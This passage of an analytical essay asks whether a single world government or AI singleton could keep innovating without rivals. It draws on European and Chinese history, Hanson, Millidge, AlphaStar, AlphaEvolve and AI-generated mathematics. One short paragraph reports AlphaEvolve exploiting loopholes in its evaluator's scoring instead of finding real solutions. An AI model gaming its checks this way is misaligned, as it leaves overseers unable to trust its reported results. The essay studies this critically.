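Some invented figures show how much the number of societies could matter. Suppose that each society is creative in one century out of five, at random. Ten independent societies would include at least one creative society in about 89 per cent of centuries (1 − 0.8¹⁰), compared with 20 per cent for a single society. Over a very long future, the single society would still produce a great deal, but with long interruptions.

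That calculation assumes that a stagnant society can recover without help. If recovery needs a foreign threat or a foreign example, a world society might have one creative period and never another. Cardwell's law doesn't show which assumption is right, because it is based on nations that all had neighbours. It also doesn't distinguish losing the lead from ceasing to invent. Britain fell behind the United States and Germany, but British inventors later produced the steam turbine and a working jet engine. Britain's later record might have looked like steady progress if there had been no other country to compare it with.

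Not knowing what makes a society creative is a reason to keep several societies, since a world government could adopt the right institutions if anyone knew what they were. The Christian Science Monitor's *Technological Creativity* states that no conditions are sufficient to make a society creative, and concludes that the world should therefore preserve a measure of diversity.

### Other explanations for Europe

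Europe had many rulers for about a thousand years after the western Roman Empire fell, and for most of that time it was not technologically ahead of China, so division alone cannot explain its later lead. India also spent long periods divided among rival states without having an industrial revolution.

Mokyr answers that Europe combined political division with a shared scholarly culture, the Republic of Letters. Its members wrote to one another across borders, read the same books and criticized one another's work, so a thinker in a small state could reach readers all over the continent. It was a form of coordination with customs and a common purpose but no ruler, so no prince or church could easily take it over. In *Creativity, Diversity, and Technological Development*, Mokyr adds that creative people could move around Europe, which kept any single ruler from controlling them.

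In this account, coordination matters as much as rivalry. Publishing Galileo in Leiden would have achieved little if readers there had not understood him or known who he was. And if Europe's scholars had all answered to one academy, their common culture might have helped it suppress him.

Other historians give politics a smaller part. Kenneth Pomeranz emphasizes Britain's conveniently located coal and the land and resources that Europeans took in the Americas. Robert Allen argues that high wages and cheap coal made it profitable in Britain to replace workers with machines. These explanations account better than political division for why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain rather than in, say, equally divided Italy, but they are less helpful in explaining why Europe's authorities failed to suppress the new science. Both kinds of cause may have been necessary, and historians can't test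 them separately because the first industrialization happened only once.

Europe's division into rival states did not guarantee innovation either, since one state can win the competition between them and end it. *Mokyr on Enlightenment* (2017) quotes Mokyr's view that fairly small changes to history could have left Europe under a Catholic regime hostile to new ideas.

Europe's rivalries were also destructive. The Strasbourg edition of the *Dialogue* appeared in the middle of the Thirty Years' War, in which fighting, hunger and disease killed several million people in central Europe. Some of the dead would have been inventors or scholars, and the taxes that funded the armies could have paid for other things. Evidence that a divided Europe was inventive does not show that a peaceful Europe with the same freedom to publish and move would have been less inventive.

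### China united and divided

China offers a better comparison in one respect, because it alternated several times between unity and division. The economist Yasheng Huang and his colleagues spent six years building a database from historical surveys of Chinese technology, including the 27 volumes by Joseph Needham and his collaborators. *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (Jesus College, Cambridge, 2023) reports that the database contains 10,350 inventions from the fifth century BC to the nineteenth century AD. Huang calculates the number of inventions per person in each period. This number was highest between about 220 and 580, after the Han dynasty collapsed and before the Sui dynasty reunited the country. Several kingdoms fought one another during this period, and different ideas and religions flourished.

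Historians often date China's technological decline to the sixteenth or seventeenth century. *Reframing the Needham Question* (Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, 2025) reports that Huang's group dates the start of the decline to the late sixth century and attributes it largely to the civil service examinations, which the Sui dynasty made into a regular system.

These examinations were fiercely competitive. In ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation*, Huang explains that the examiners in the first two rounds did not know whose papers they were marking, and that he found no effect of family background on those results in his statistical tests. But success led to only one career, in the imperial bureaucracy, and all the candidates prepared for it in much the same way. Imperial China's ablest men competed hard with each other, but the state judged them in very few ways. Mill's fear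 that general competition could make people alike fits this case better than his claim that China had stood still.

Dividing inventions by population can show a decline even when total output rises. If one period has 50 million people and 500 inventions, and a later one has 100 million people and 800 inventions, the score falls from 10 per million to 8. A per-head score is a reasonable measure of how well a society uses its people's talents, but total output matters more to whether novelty runs out. The audience at Jesus College also questioned the population figures and Huang's decision to give every invention equal weight.

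There is another difficulty with the dates. Stanford SCCEI's *Lessons of History* reports that Huang's "peak era" ran from the fourth century BC to the sixth century AD. For more than 400 of those years, the Qin and Han emperors ruled a largely united China. Inventiveness may have been even higher after the Han fell, but centuries of unity had not ended it.

The Song dynasty (960–1279) is even harder to reconcile with Huang's thesis. He credits it with gunpowder, printing and the compass. All three have earlier roots, but people in Song China developed them into bombs, movable type and a compass for navigation. Huang told ChinaTalk that the Song "does present a challenge to our thesis". His group has since weighted inventions by importance, and the period of division still ranks ahead, partly because of its advances in mathematics.

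The Song had powerful neighbours, although Huang treats it as a unified empire. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *History of science and technology in China* lists the Liao, Western Xia and Jin states alongside it, and in 1127 the Jin took the northern part of its territory. The Song therefore had good reason to want better weapons. Its record is compatible with the claim that outside rivals encourage invention. It is less compatible with the claim that examinations and central rule discourage invention, because the Song greatly expanded the examinations. Mokyr also lists the Song among the modified command economies, where he would expect stronger resistance to new technology.

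Chen, Hu and Lin (2026), in *War and Demand for Technology*, measured unity with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists normally use for markets. It adds up the squares of each state's share, so one state with everything scores 1, while four equal states score 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Since 770 BC, more unified periods had fewer external wars and fewer military innovations per head. Internal conflicts were associated with less military innovation, possibly because a government could deal with rebels better by reforming itself than by improving its weapons.

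Chen and colleagues also studied objects from graves. Between 1700 and 221 BC, bronze first appeared in regions where wars were frequent, and from 770 BC those regions put a larger share of their bronze into military objects. This evidence supports a link between foreign threats and demand for weapons, but it does not show that such threats led to more new medicines, crops or mathematics. A ruler who diverted skilled people to weapons might have had fewer of these.

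Huang told The China Project that a successful country needs both "scale" (uniformity and the capacity to organize) and "scope" (differences of opinion, values and ideology). He therefore doesn't conclude that China should have stayed divided. He credits much of China's growth between 1978 and 2018 to competition between its regions under central political control, which gave the country some of the variety of a divided China without the wars.

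### Would a world government rot?

*Will World Government Rot?*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives a more general reason to worry about a world without outsiders. Hanson observes that some systems, such as the whole biosphere or an industry with many firms, seem to accumulate innovations indefinitely. Others, including organisms, large computer programs and empires, become rigid and die. The larger systems carry on by replacing the parts that wear out. Hanson asks which kind of system a world government would be. If it resembles a single firm more than an industry, there will be nothing outside it to take its place.

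Hanson's clearest mechanism comes from software. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, usually in a hurry, and parts that were once separate come to depend on one another. A program with 10 parts has 45 pairs that could interact, while one with 100 parts has 4,950. Each change then risks breaking something else, so changes take more work and become less frequent. Programmers can tidy up the structure for a while, but Hanson says they almost always discard a large system eventually and write a new one.

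The new program need not come from a competitor. A bank can replace its own software while the old version is still running, as long as someone outside the program has the authority to switch it off. A world government could replace a tax system or a ministry in the same way. Replacing itself would be much harder, because the officials who would have to approve the change would be part of the system being replaced.

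In Hanson's example from law, a central authority carried out such a renewal. Laws also grow more complicated and harder to change, but the emperor Justinian had the Roman code reorganized and simplified, and Napoleon later adapted it. Justinian did not need a rival legal system to do this. Conquest, however, helped spread Napoleon's version across Europe, where it replaced older laws that local rulers might otherwise have kept.

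The evidence on firms is mixed. Hanson cites one study in which a firm's risk of failing did not depend on its age, and another in which older firms grew more slowly. He concludes that firms rot. But slow growth can mean that a firm has already reached most of its customers, and Samsung, founded in 1938, was still moving into new industries seventy years later. A constant failure rate, though, does not prove that firms stay healthy. Weak firms tend to fail early and leave a stronger group behind, so the overall rate could stay level even if each survivor was becoming more fragile.

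### Ageing states

Hanson later added *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) to his list of evidence. The paper studies premodern states with methods used to study human lifespans. It covers 324 states over five thousand years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off, whereas a person's risk of dying keeps doubling every six or seven years. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few at others' expense may have made older states more fragile.

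Counting the deaths of states is difficult. Luke Kemp, who co-wrote the study, describes the problems in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024), which dates more than 440 states. The dataset counts a complete collapse as a state's end, but also a change of dynasty in China or Rome's move from republic to empire. Kemp and a colleague left out 30 political units because their dates were too uncertain or because they might not qualify as states. An earlier study of 42 empires found that they did not become more likely to end as they got older, and the risk was the same at 20 years as at 200.

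Even if states do age, the study measured survival, which is a poor guide to inventiveness. In the period Huang identifies as China's most inventive, kingdoms were short-lived. Hanson's purpose requires knowing whether states invent less as they grow older, which a list of founding and ending dates doesn't show.

The levelling-off also has two possible explanations. Some states may have learned to renew themselves. Tim Lenton, another co-author, told Washington State University that some past societies survived crises and lived much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do so. The other possibility is just that the fragile states had already gone. If renewal from within explains even a few cases, replacement from outside is not the only way to overcome rigidity.

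Hanson offers his argument as one consideration to weigh against the benefits of global governance, and asks whether a very simple and modular world government might avoid the problem. He also points out that much of the danger could arise without a world government, because officials and experts in different countries increasingly belong to one community and are reluctant to depart from its consensus on matters like medicine, finance and nuclear power. He blames strict and globally similar regulation for much of the rise in the cost of nuclear energy. Whether or not he is right about that, an inventor has little more choice among nearly two hundred states that make the same decision than under a single government. Europe in Galileo's time offered more choice because its authorities disagreed, even though there were fewer of them in practice.

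### A ruler without heirs or factions

A declining empire usually falls, and other people take over its land and sometimes its inventions. Bostrom noted that a bad singleton would lose the correction that comes from invasion, emigration and foreign examples, and he also thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable. Surveillance and mind control could let it prevent every challenge from within. It might then become as rigid as any old empire but never fall.

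But he warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid and unimaginative like a large human bureaucracy, since it might be a superintelligent machine. The guilds that blocked new presses were protecting their members' livelihoods, and a machine with a single set of goals might contain no groups with interests of their own to protect. It would also have no heirs to fight over succession. It could learn of a failed harvest in a distant province at once, while a Chinese emperor had to wait for reports from officials who might be hiding it. If factions, succession and poor communication caused past empires to stagnate, their history may be a poor guide to what such a machine would do.

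But these human weaknesses have sometimes helped innovation. Soviet geneticists could resume their work only when Khrushchev lost power, and France's policy towards new technology changed from weak conservatism to active support between 1780 and 1830 as its governments came and went. A ruler that never died or lost office would need some other way to abandon a policy it was committed to. Poor communication protected Galileo's books because the authorities trying to suppress them could not find every copy or act together. A government that knew everything its subjects wrote could correct its mistaken policies faster, but could also enforce them more completely.

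Software becomes rigid when its parts depend on one another in ways nobody fully understands, which can also happen without selfish factions. A machine singleton might be more exposed to this kind of rigidity than a human government. But an intelligent enough machine might understand its own structure and rewrite it, which human programmers rarely manage with large systems. The history of guilds and dynasties provides no evidence about whether it could.

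Greater competence would also widen the range of outcomes. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that societies may have relied so much on competition in the past because their governments were not very good at running things. He invented futarchy, a system in which voters choose the goals and betting markets help choose the policies. He admits that if it works as well as he hopes, governments would take over more of life and might even form a world government. Places that used this power for harmful goals would decline faster, while others could use it to correct their faults. Hanson expects the second group to do better in the long run, after a possibly painful transition. But under a world government, that group would exist only if the government let some places choose differently.

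## Could a single coordinated agent generate enough variety within itself?

A world government could get variety by letting some places choose differently. A singleton made of software might also get it from its own thinking. In July 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge asked on his blog whether exploration inside a singleton could match the exploration that independent agents do without anyone planning it. He leans towards yes but doesn't consider the question settled.

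Millidge argues that some of the reasons for having many agents instead of one exist only because large systems are hard to coordinate. Messages travel slowly, officials look after their own interests, and departments work against each other. He expects better communication and better alignment (methods that make AI systems pursue their intended goals) to remove most of these problems. Independent agents would still be useful even if every part of the system were loyal, because they know things about their own surroundings and try things that a central authority would not have thought worth trying.

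Millidge expects local knowledge to matter less as communication and computing improve, much as later critics of Hayek have argued. He worries more about exploration, because large companies rarely develop start-ups as well as the outside economy does, and successful scientists often stay in the field that made their name. But he attributes most of this to limits that a singleton could escape. Companies hesitate to build products that would take their own customers, and they won't give the founders of internal start-ups the large ownership stakes that motivate founders elsewhere. A singleton with aligned parts would not have to bargain with founders, and it could follow many careers at once, while a scientist has only one.

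Bostrom suggested in 2005 that a superintelligent singleton might use evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity, if that helped it achieve its goals. Millidge agrees that this would be possible. Mutations are mostly independent random changes, which a computer can easily produce.

Random change is a slow way to invent, though. Suppose an invention takes 20 steps, with three options at each step, only one of which leads to the next. Someone who chooses at random will complete it about once in 3.5 billion tries. An entrepreneur who picks the right option nine times out of ten will complete it about once in eight. To explore as far as entrepreneurs do, a singleton would therefore need minds within it that pursue their own ideas. These minds would have to differ from the singleton enough to try what it would not, and later bring their discoveries back.

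Millidge worries mainly about correlated failure. A singleton might use its model of the world to decide what to measure, then correct the model using only those measurements. Even when exploring, it could keep following the kinds of path that had worked before. He therefore thinks its thinking should be partly "self-repelling", so that having followed a path counts against following it again. It would also need several evaluators, because a single evaluator's mistake could close a path to every explorer.

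### Fifty attempts and one evaluator

Suppose only one approach can lead to a cure for a disease, and each attempt using it has a 5 per cent chance of success. If fifty teams try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent.

Now suppose all fifty teams need the approval of the same evaluator, who has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly ruling out the approach that works. If that happens, all fifty attempts fail. The chance of finding the cure drops to 0.7 × 0.92, or about 65 per cent. Adding more teams helps very little, because even an unlimited number of attempts can't raise the chance above 70 per cent.

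If five evaluators decide independently, with each deciding for ten of the teams, a group's chance of success is 0.7 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 28 per cent. The chance that at least one group succeeds is 1 − 0.72⁵, or about 81 per cent. With unlimited attempts, the search fails only if all five evaluators make the same mistake, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent.

| Who decides | Chance with 50 attempts | Chance with unlimited attempts |
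|---|---|---|
| An evaluator who is never wrong | 92% | 100% |
| One evaluator, wrong 30% of the time | 65% | 70% |
| Five such evaluators, independent | 81% | 99.8% |
| Five such evaluators, who all share one mistake 10% of the time | 76% | 90% |

In the last row, each evaluator is still wrong 30 per cent of the time, but in a tenth of cases all five are wrong together, perhaps because they read the same textbook. This small overlap removes much of the benefit of having five evaluators. Even a hundred evaluators who had all read that textbook could not reach a combined accuracy above 90 per cent.

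The improvement from 65 to 81 per cent comes entirely from the evaluators' independence, and they need not be rivals. One foundation could employ all five, forbid them to compare notes before deciding, and share the credit equally. Five rival companies that all took advice from the same consultant would be back at 65 per cent. Rivalry may still help by motivating people to make the attempts, which the example takes for granted, or by giving evaluators a reason to disagree.

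### Groups that share less

People who can all see one another's work may lose their independence even without a common evaluator. In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (2007), Lazer and Friedman simulated agents working on a complex problem, with the less successful copying the more successful. Networks that spread information quickly did better at first but worse in the long run, because the agents soon settled on one fairly good solution. In slower networks, more agents kept working on alternatives, and some of them found better solutions.

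In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested a similar idea on 144 students in Montpellier. Each student had 72 attempts to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients at a time. Students started with six ingredients, which allowed 56 combinations. Certain combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths, A and B. A student on either path could reach its third-level ingredient, A3 or B3, but needed both to go further.

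The students worked in groups of six, with 12 groups in each of two conditions. In the fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies after each attempt. In the partly connected groups, students worked in pairs and saw only their partner's remedies for the first 36 attempts. After that, individual students occasionally moved to another pair for three attempts and then returned.

| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
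|---|---|---|
| Found A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| Found B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Found both | 0% | 58.3% |

Seven partly connected groups found both ingredients, and all seven combined them. The fully connected groups scored higher early on but produced their best remedies after only 35 attempts on average. Their players usually adopted a new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery, so the whole group soon followed one path. By then, starting on the other path would have lowered their scores for a while.

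Separation did not always produce variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to choose the same path. Contact also destroyed variety in two groups, where a pair gave up its own path after seeing that another pair had a higher score.

Derex and Boyd designed the task so that progress would require both paths. They mention an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts in which better-connected groups did better, but players in that task could jump to any position on a map, so a poor early choice did not trap them. Nobody in Derex and Boyd's experiment could forget a discovery, whereas a small isolated community might lose a skill when the last person who has it dies. Derex and Boyd expected a moderate amount of contact to work best outside the laboratory, and Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) reached that conclusion about fragmented populations in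 *Divide and conquer*.

The students were not competing, since each earned money for their own score and lost nothing when someone else did well. The experimenters imposed the separation between them, and a singleton could do the same to parts of itself. It would have to withhold useful information from those parts and accept worse results in the short run. If it instead used its fast communication to tell every part about every success, it would resemble the fully connected groups.

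### Opponents by design

A central authority can also create competitors. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, an AI system that learned to play a computer game in which players build armies and fight. An agent that practises only against itself can get caught in cycles like those of the Core War programs.

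DeepMind therefore trained 12 agents in a league. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, learned to beat all the others and earlier versions of themselves. Three "main exploiters" played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses. Six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. The training program periodically saved a copy of an agent as a permanent opponent. It could then reset an exploiter to its starting state so that the exploiter would look for new weaknesses. After 44 days the league contained almost 900 players, and the main agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated human players.

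Vinyals and colleagues tested the exploiters' contribution in a smaller version of the league. Main agents that trained without exploiters reached a skill rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The total gain was 284 points, a gap at which the stronger player should win about 84 per cent of games on the usual scale.

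AlphaStar's agents did compete, since one could win only if another lost. But DeepMind decided how many there would be, whom each would play and when to reset them, and it included the exploiter agents only to improve the main agents. Millidge regards AlphaStar as strong evidence that one designer can organize exploration within a single system.

But the league did not create all its variety itself. Its agents began by imitating recorded human games, and the training rewarded some of them for following strategies that people had used. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that is good with ground troops plays worse as soon as it starts building aircraft, so it is very unlikely to learn to use aircraft well by trial and error alone. An agent trained without any human data had a rating of only 149. It therefore matters that the missing variety came from thousands of people who had played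 the game independently of DeepMind.

A league also doesn't guarantee much variety. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a smaller imitation of the league, with one main agent and four exploiters. Its agents kept improving, but their range of strategies remained very limited. More computing power might have widened the range.

### Evolution inside one company

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a system that applies the same principle to computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. Language models write altered versions, the evaluator scores them, and the better ones become the starting points for further changes. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system maintains variety with MAP-Elites or with "islands", populations that evolve mostly apart, rather like the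 pairs of students in Montpellier. The programs compete with one another, but all of them serve the company's purposes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google has used some of the resulting algorithms in its own infrastructure.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. It sometimes did better when it occasionally used a cheaper language model alongside the most powerful one. The cheaper model's ideas were generally worse, but they added variety. This supports Millidge's view that a central system can produce useful variety on purpose.

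AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes in the evaluator's scoring instead of real solutions, for example when the evaluator checked a condition only at certain points rather than everywhere. One such flaw can distort the scores of every program, however varied the programs are.

Outside knowledge also made a large difference. In one problem, the aim was to find the smallest possible set of points with a certain geometric property, in a space of q² points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly q log q points. When Georgiev and colleagues told it that a set could leave out about q^1.5 points, a much larger number when q is large, it soon began to find such sets, even without being told how to build one. Independent societies can give each other the same sort of hint by succeeding at something. A singleton with no neighbours would have to get such hints from parts of itself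 that were still working on the problem.

Other evolutionary systems fall well short of Millidge's self-repelling search. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems that work similarly to AlphaEvolve. About 30 per cent of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run. Restoring a deleted line can be sensible, but so much repetition suggests that the searches often returned to code they had already tried. The systems mostly adjusted numbers, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to improve its score.

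The scores could also be misleading. In the programming contests, each system saw its results on public tests but not on the private tests that determined its ranking. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests while a second lost 1,610, even though the second system's public score had risen. Anyone relying only on the second system would have thought it was improving.

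### Do language models keep having the same ideas?

If a singleton used language models as its inventors and evaluators, it would need them to differ from one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

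Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1, as their reference point, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8. The original answers exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some sameness remained after the correction.

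Nobody has established whether people would give more varied answers. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online but discarded the responses because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

They also tested whether better instructions could increase variety, using 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. With the plain request, 80.5 per cent of the answers about time mentioned a river. Telling a model that it was a poet known for startling images more than tripled one measure of variety across 12 topics. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread) rose only from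 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. The new instructions may mostly have produced different words for the same few ideas.

The instructions also increased variety within each model more reliably than differences between models. Even fiercely competing AI companies might therefore not supply independent judges if their models have learned from much the same text.

### New constructions in mathematics

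AI systems also produced original mathematics in 2026. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model had not invented anything fundamentally new, and its tools were already familiar in other parts of mathematics.

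Later results went further. In August, OpenAI's Astra model constructed a non-sofic group, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. A group is a system of operations, such as rotations, that can be combined and undone. A non-sofic group is one that rearrangements of finitely many objects cannot approximate, and mathematicians had not known whether any existed. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, was struck by how easy the example was to describe. In October, OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are very hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. Her first reaction was that much of OpenAI's proof was unclear and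 that it read as if someone on psychedelics had written it.

Another of OpenAI's results overturned a widely shared expert judgement. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^ω steps when n is large, and computer scientists had been trying to find the smallest possible ω since the 1960s. In November, OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls hearing colleagues express "extreme confidence" that the answer was 2. If those colleagues had controlled all the field's funding, they might have seen no point in funding a search for a proof that ω is larger than 2.

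These proofs are compatible with the evidence of sameness, because the metaphor studies measured what models usually produce, while a mathematical search needs only one unusual idea that works. Mathematicians can also test an idea independently of their own opinions. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The result included 17.4 million lines for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. Lean accepts a valid argument even if every expert expected the opposite conclusion, but no such checker exists for a metaphor, a research proposal or a new way of raising children.

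To innovate without end, a singleton would have to keep finding new questions worth asking, as well as proving answers to questions that somebody has already asked. In August, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*. He also said that Astra had tried other major problems without success, which the proofs of October and November have since made out of date. But the Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, and people had posed the other famous problems too.

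The laboratories behind these proofs are rivals, so the results are not evidence of what an organization would do without rivals. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP are different, which means that no reasonably short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent of a large table of numbers. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who also felt the pressure and rushed to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of OpenAI's result.

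Millidge thinks a singleton could explore more efficiently than rivals do, because it would not have several explorers unknowingly following the same idea. The two VP and VNP proofs differed in strength, although they look like this kind of duplication. Anthropic proved that the computation needs at least about exp(log^(4/3) n) steps, and OpenAI proved a weaker lower bound of about exp(log^(5/4) n). A singleton that cancelled one project to save money might have cancelled the one that gave the stronger result.

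### Paying for what looks like a mistake

A singleton would have to fund work it believed was mistaken. Millidge stresses that producing variation is easy compared with sustaining it "against the better judgment of the singleton itself". Good start-up ideas often look bad at first, so an internal team would need money and some freedom from its evaluators for years. The singleton would also have to avoid funding an endless supply of ideas that really are bad.

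The earlier example shows how difficult this balance is. Suppose the single evaluator, which is wrong 30 per cent of the time, reserves ten of the fifty attempts for an approach it has ruled out. If its judgement was right, the reserve is wasted and the chance of finding the cure falls from 92 to 87 per cent. If its judgement was wrong, the chance rises from zero to 40 per cent. Overall, the chance rises from 65 to 73 per cent.

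But that assumes there is only one rejected approach. If the evaluator has rejected twenty and spreads its ten attempts among them at random, the approach that works has a 50 per cent chance of being tried once. The chance of a cure when the evaluator is wrong is then 2.5 per cent, and the overall chance falls to about 62 per cent, which is worse than having no reserve. A singleton with vast resources could try every rejected approach many more times, so its resources might matter more here than its judgement. With unlimited attempts, even a random reserve would eventually find the cure.

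Millidge therefore treats random exploration as a last resort that wastes a lot of effort but never permanently rules out any path. He adds that the ideal way to explore is already known in theory. An agent could assign a probability to every hypothesis, work out how much each possible experiment would teach it, and choose the most informative one. The exact calculation is far too large to carry out, and it covers only the hypotheses the agent started with. No evidence can raise a probability of zero, and an agent can't assign any probability to an idea it can't express.

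Better alignment would help with some of this. An aligned team would not hide its failures to protect its budget, and an aligned ministry would not block an invention just because it made the ministry unnecessary. But if all the teams have the same values and the same picture of the world, they may all wrongly agree with the centre that an idea is hopeless. Making them more alike to prevent conflict could make such correlated failures more likely. The singleton would need teams that think differently enough to disagree with it but would still return to it out of loyalty.

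The singleton would also have to accept what its teams found. That is fairly easy when a proof passes a checker or a new reactor produces electricity, because the evidence does not depend on the centre's opinion, although the centre could still suppress it. It is harder when a team concludes that the centre has been measuring the wrong thing, because the centre might judge the team by the measure the team rejected. To prevent this, the singleton could settle beforehand how long a team would run, what results would count and which people uninvolved in the original decision would assess them.

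Timing is another problem. Millidge imagines the singleton's parts alternating between exploring separately and coming back together. If they meet too early, they may drop their own ideas, as two of the groups in Montpellier did. If they stay apart too long, they may no longer want to return. A group of minds that had spent a thousand years at a distant star might have its own projects and enough resources to defend them. Millidge does not know whether a singleton could keep alternating indefinitely without running out of novelty or breaking up.

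### Could its values change too?

Millidge distinguishes exploring what to do, what to believe and what to value. AlphaStar explored only the first in much depth. Its agents tried many ways to win at StarCraft, but none could have discovered that another game was more worth playing.

A singleton with a fixed goal would have the same limitation. Suppose its only goal is to make lives longer, and some of its citizens come to believe that a shorter, more adventurous life is better. The singleton would count adopting their view as a loss, however good their arguments were. It might still let them write and experiment, because adventurers sometimes discover useful medicines. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could increase its diversity to serve its goals. That would justify letting the citizens experiment, but not letting them change the goal.

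Millidge proposes that a singleton unsure of what is valuable should explore values as well as plans, and that its evaluators should represent its real uncertainty about how to judge success. If it thought there was a 10 per cent chance that adventure mattered more than long life, it would have a reason to learn how adventurous lives turn out.

But it would be hard to decide what counted as learning. People who had lived adventurously might approve of that life because it had changed them, and people who had not might disapprove because they had never tried it. The choice of judges could settle the outcome in advance. If the colonial powers of 1700 had formed a world council to judge slavery, its members would have come from societies that profited from slavery. The enslaved people could have given a different verdict at any time. On questions of value, independent evaluators may therefore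 have to include people the centre currently ignores, which requires giving them some power.

A democratic world republic could do this more easily than a machine with a fixed goal. Bostrom allows that a singleton's inhabitants could decide its goals, so a new value could spread from a few people to a majority and become policy without any rival state. Yet a singleton must, by definition, be able to prevent threats to its supremacy. Millidge observes that truly independent evaluators, free to explore different values, begin to look like a decentralized system, and he suspects that exploring values could break up the singleton. Its citizens might come to believe, for example, that nobody should have supreme power. A singleton could let them say so and even vote on it, but it would cease to be a singleton if it let them carry out the result.

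## Can competition end innovation, and would common rules prevent it?

If a singleton's citizens voted to end its supremacy, the world would return to rival powers, and rivalry can end innovation too. Competition may favour agents that give up everything except competing. It may be so intense that nobody can devote resources to an invention that takes years to bring any benefit. Or it may stop because one competitor beats the others or they all merge.

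### Agents that only compete

Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that evolution's record of producing better things is weak evidence that it will continue to do so. Even if life had died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, anyone who looked back at their own planet's history would see a success, because the other planets would have nobody to look back.

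Bostrom's first scenario starts with uploads, which are working copies of human minds on computers. Suppose engineers can separate an upload's abilities into modules and rent them out. An upload that rents an excellent arithmetic module no longer needs to know arithmetic, and may go on to rent modules for language and decision-making. More efficient uploads would gradually replace those that prefer to do these things themselves. Bostrom fears that the economy might end up full of brilliant modules with no conscious being among them. In his second scenario, the workers are conscious, but they do repetitive work all the time because art, friendship and the enjoyment of discovery no longer help them compete.

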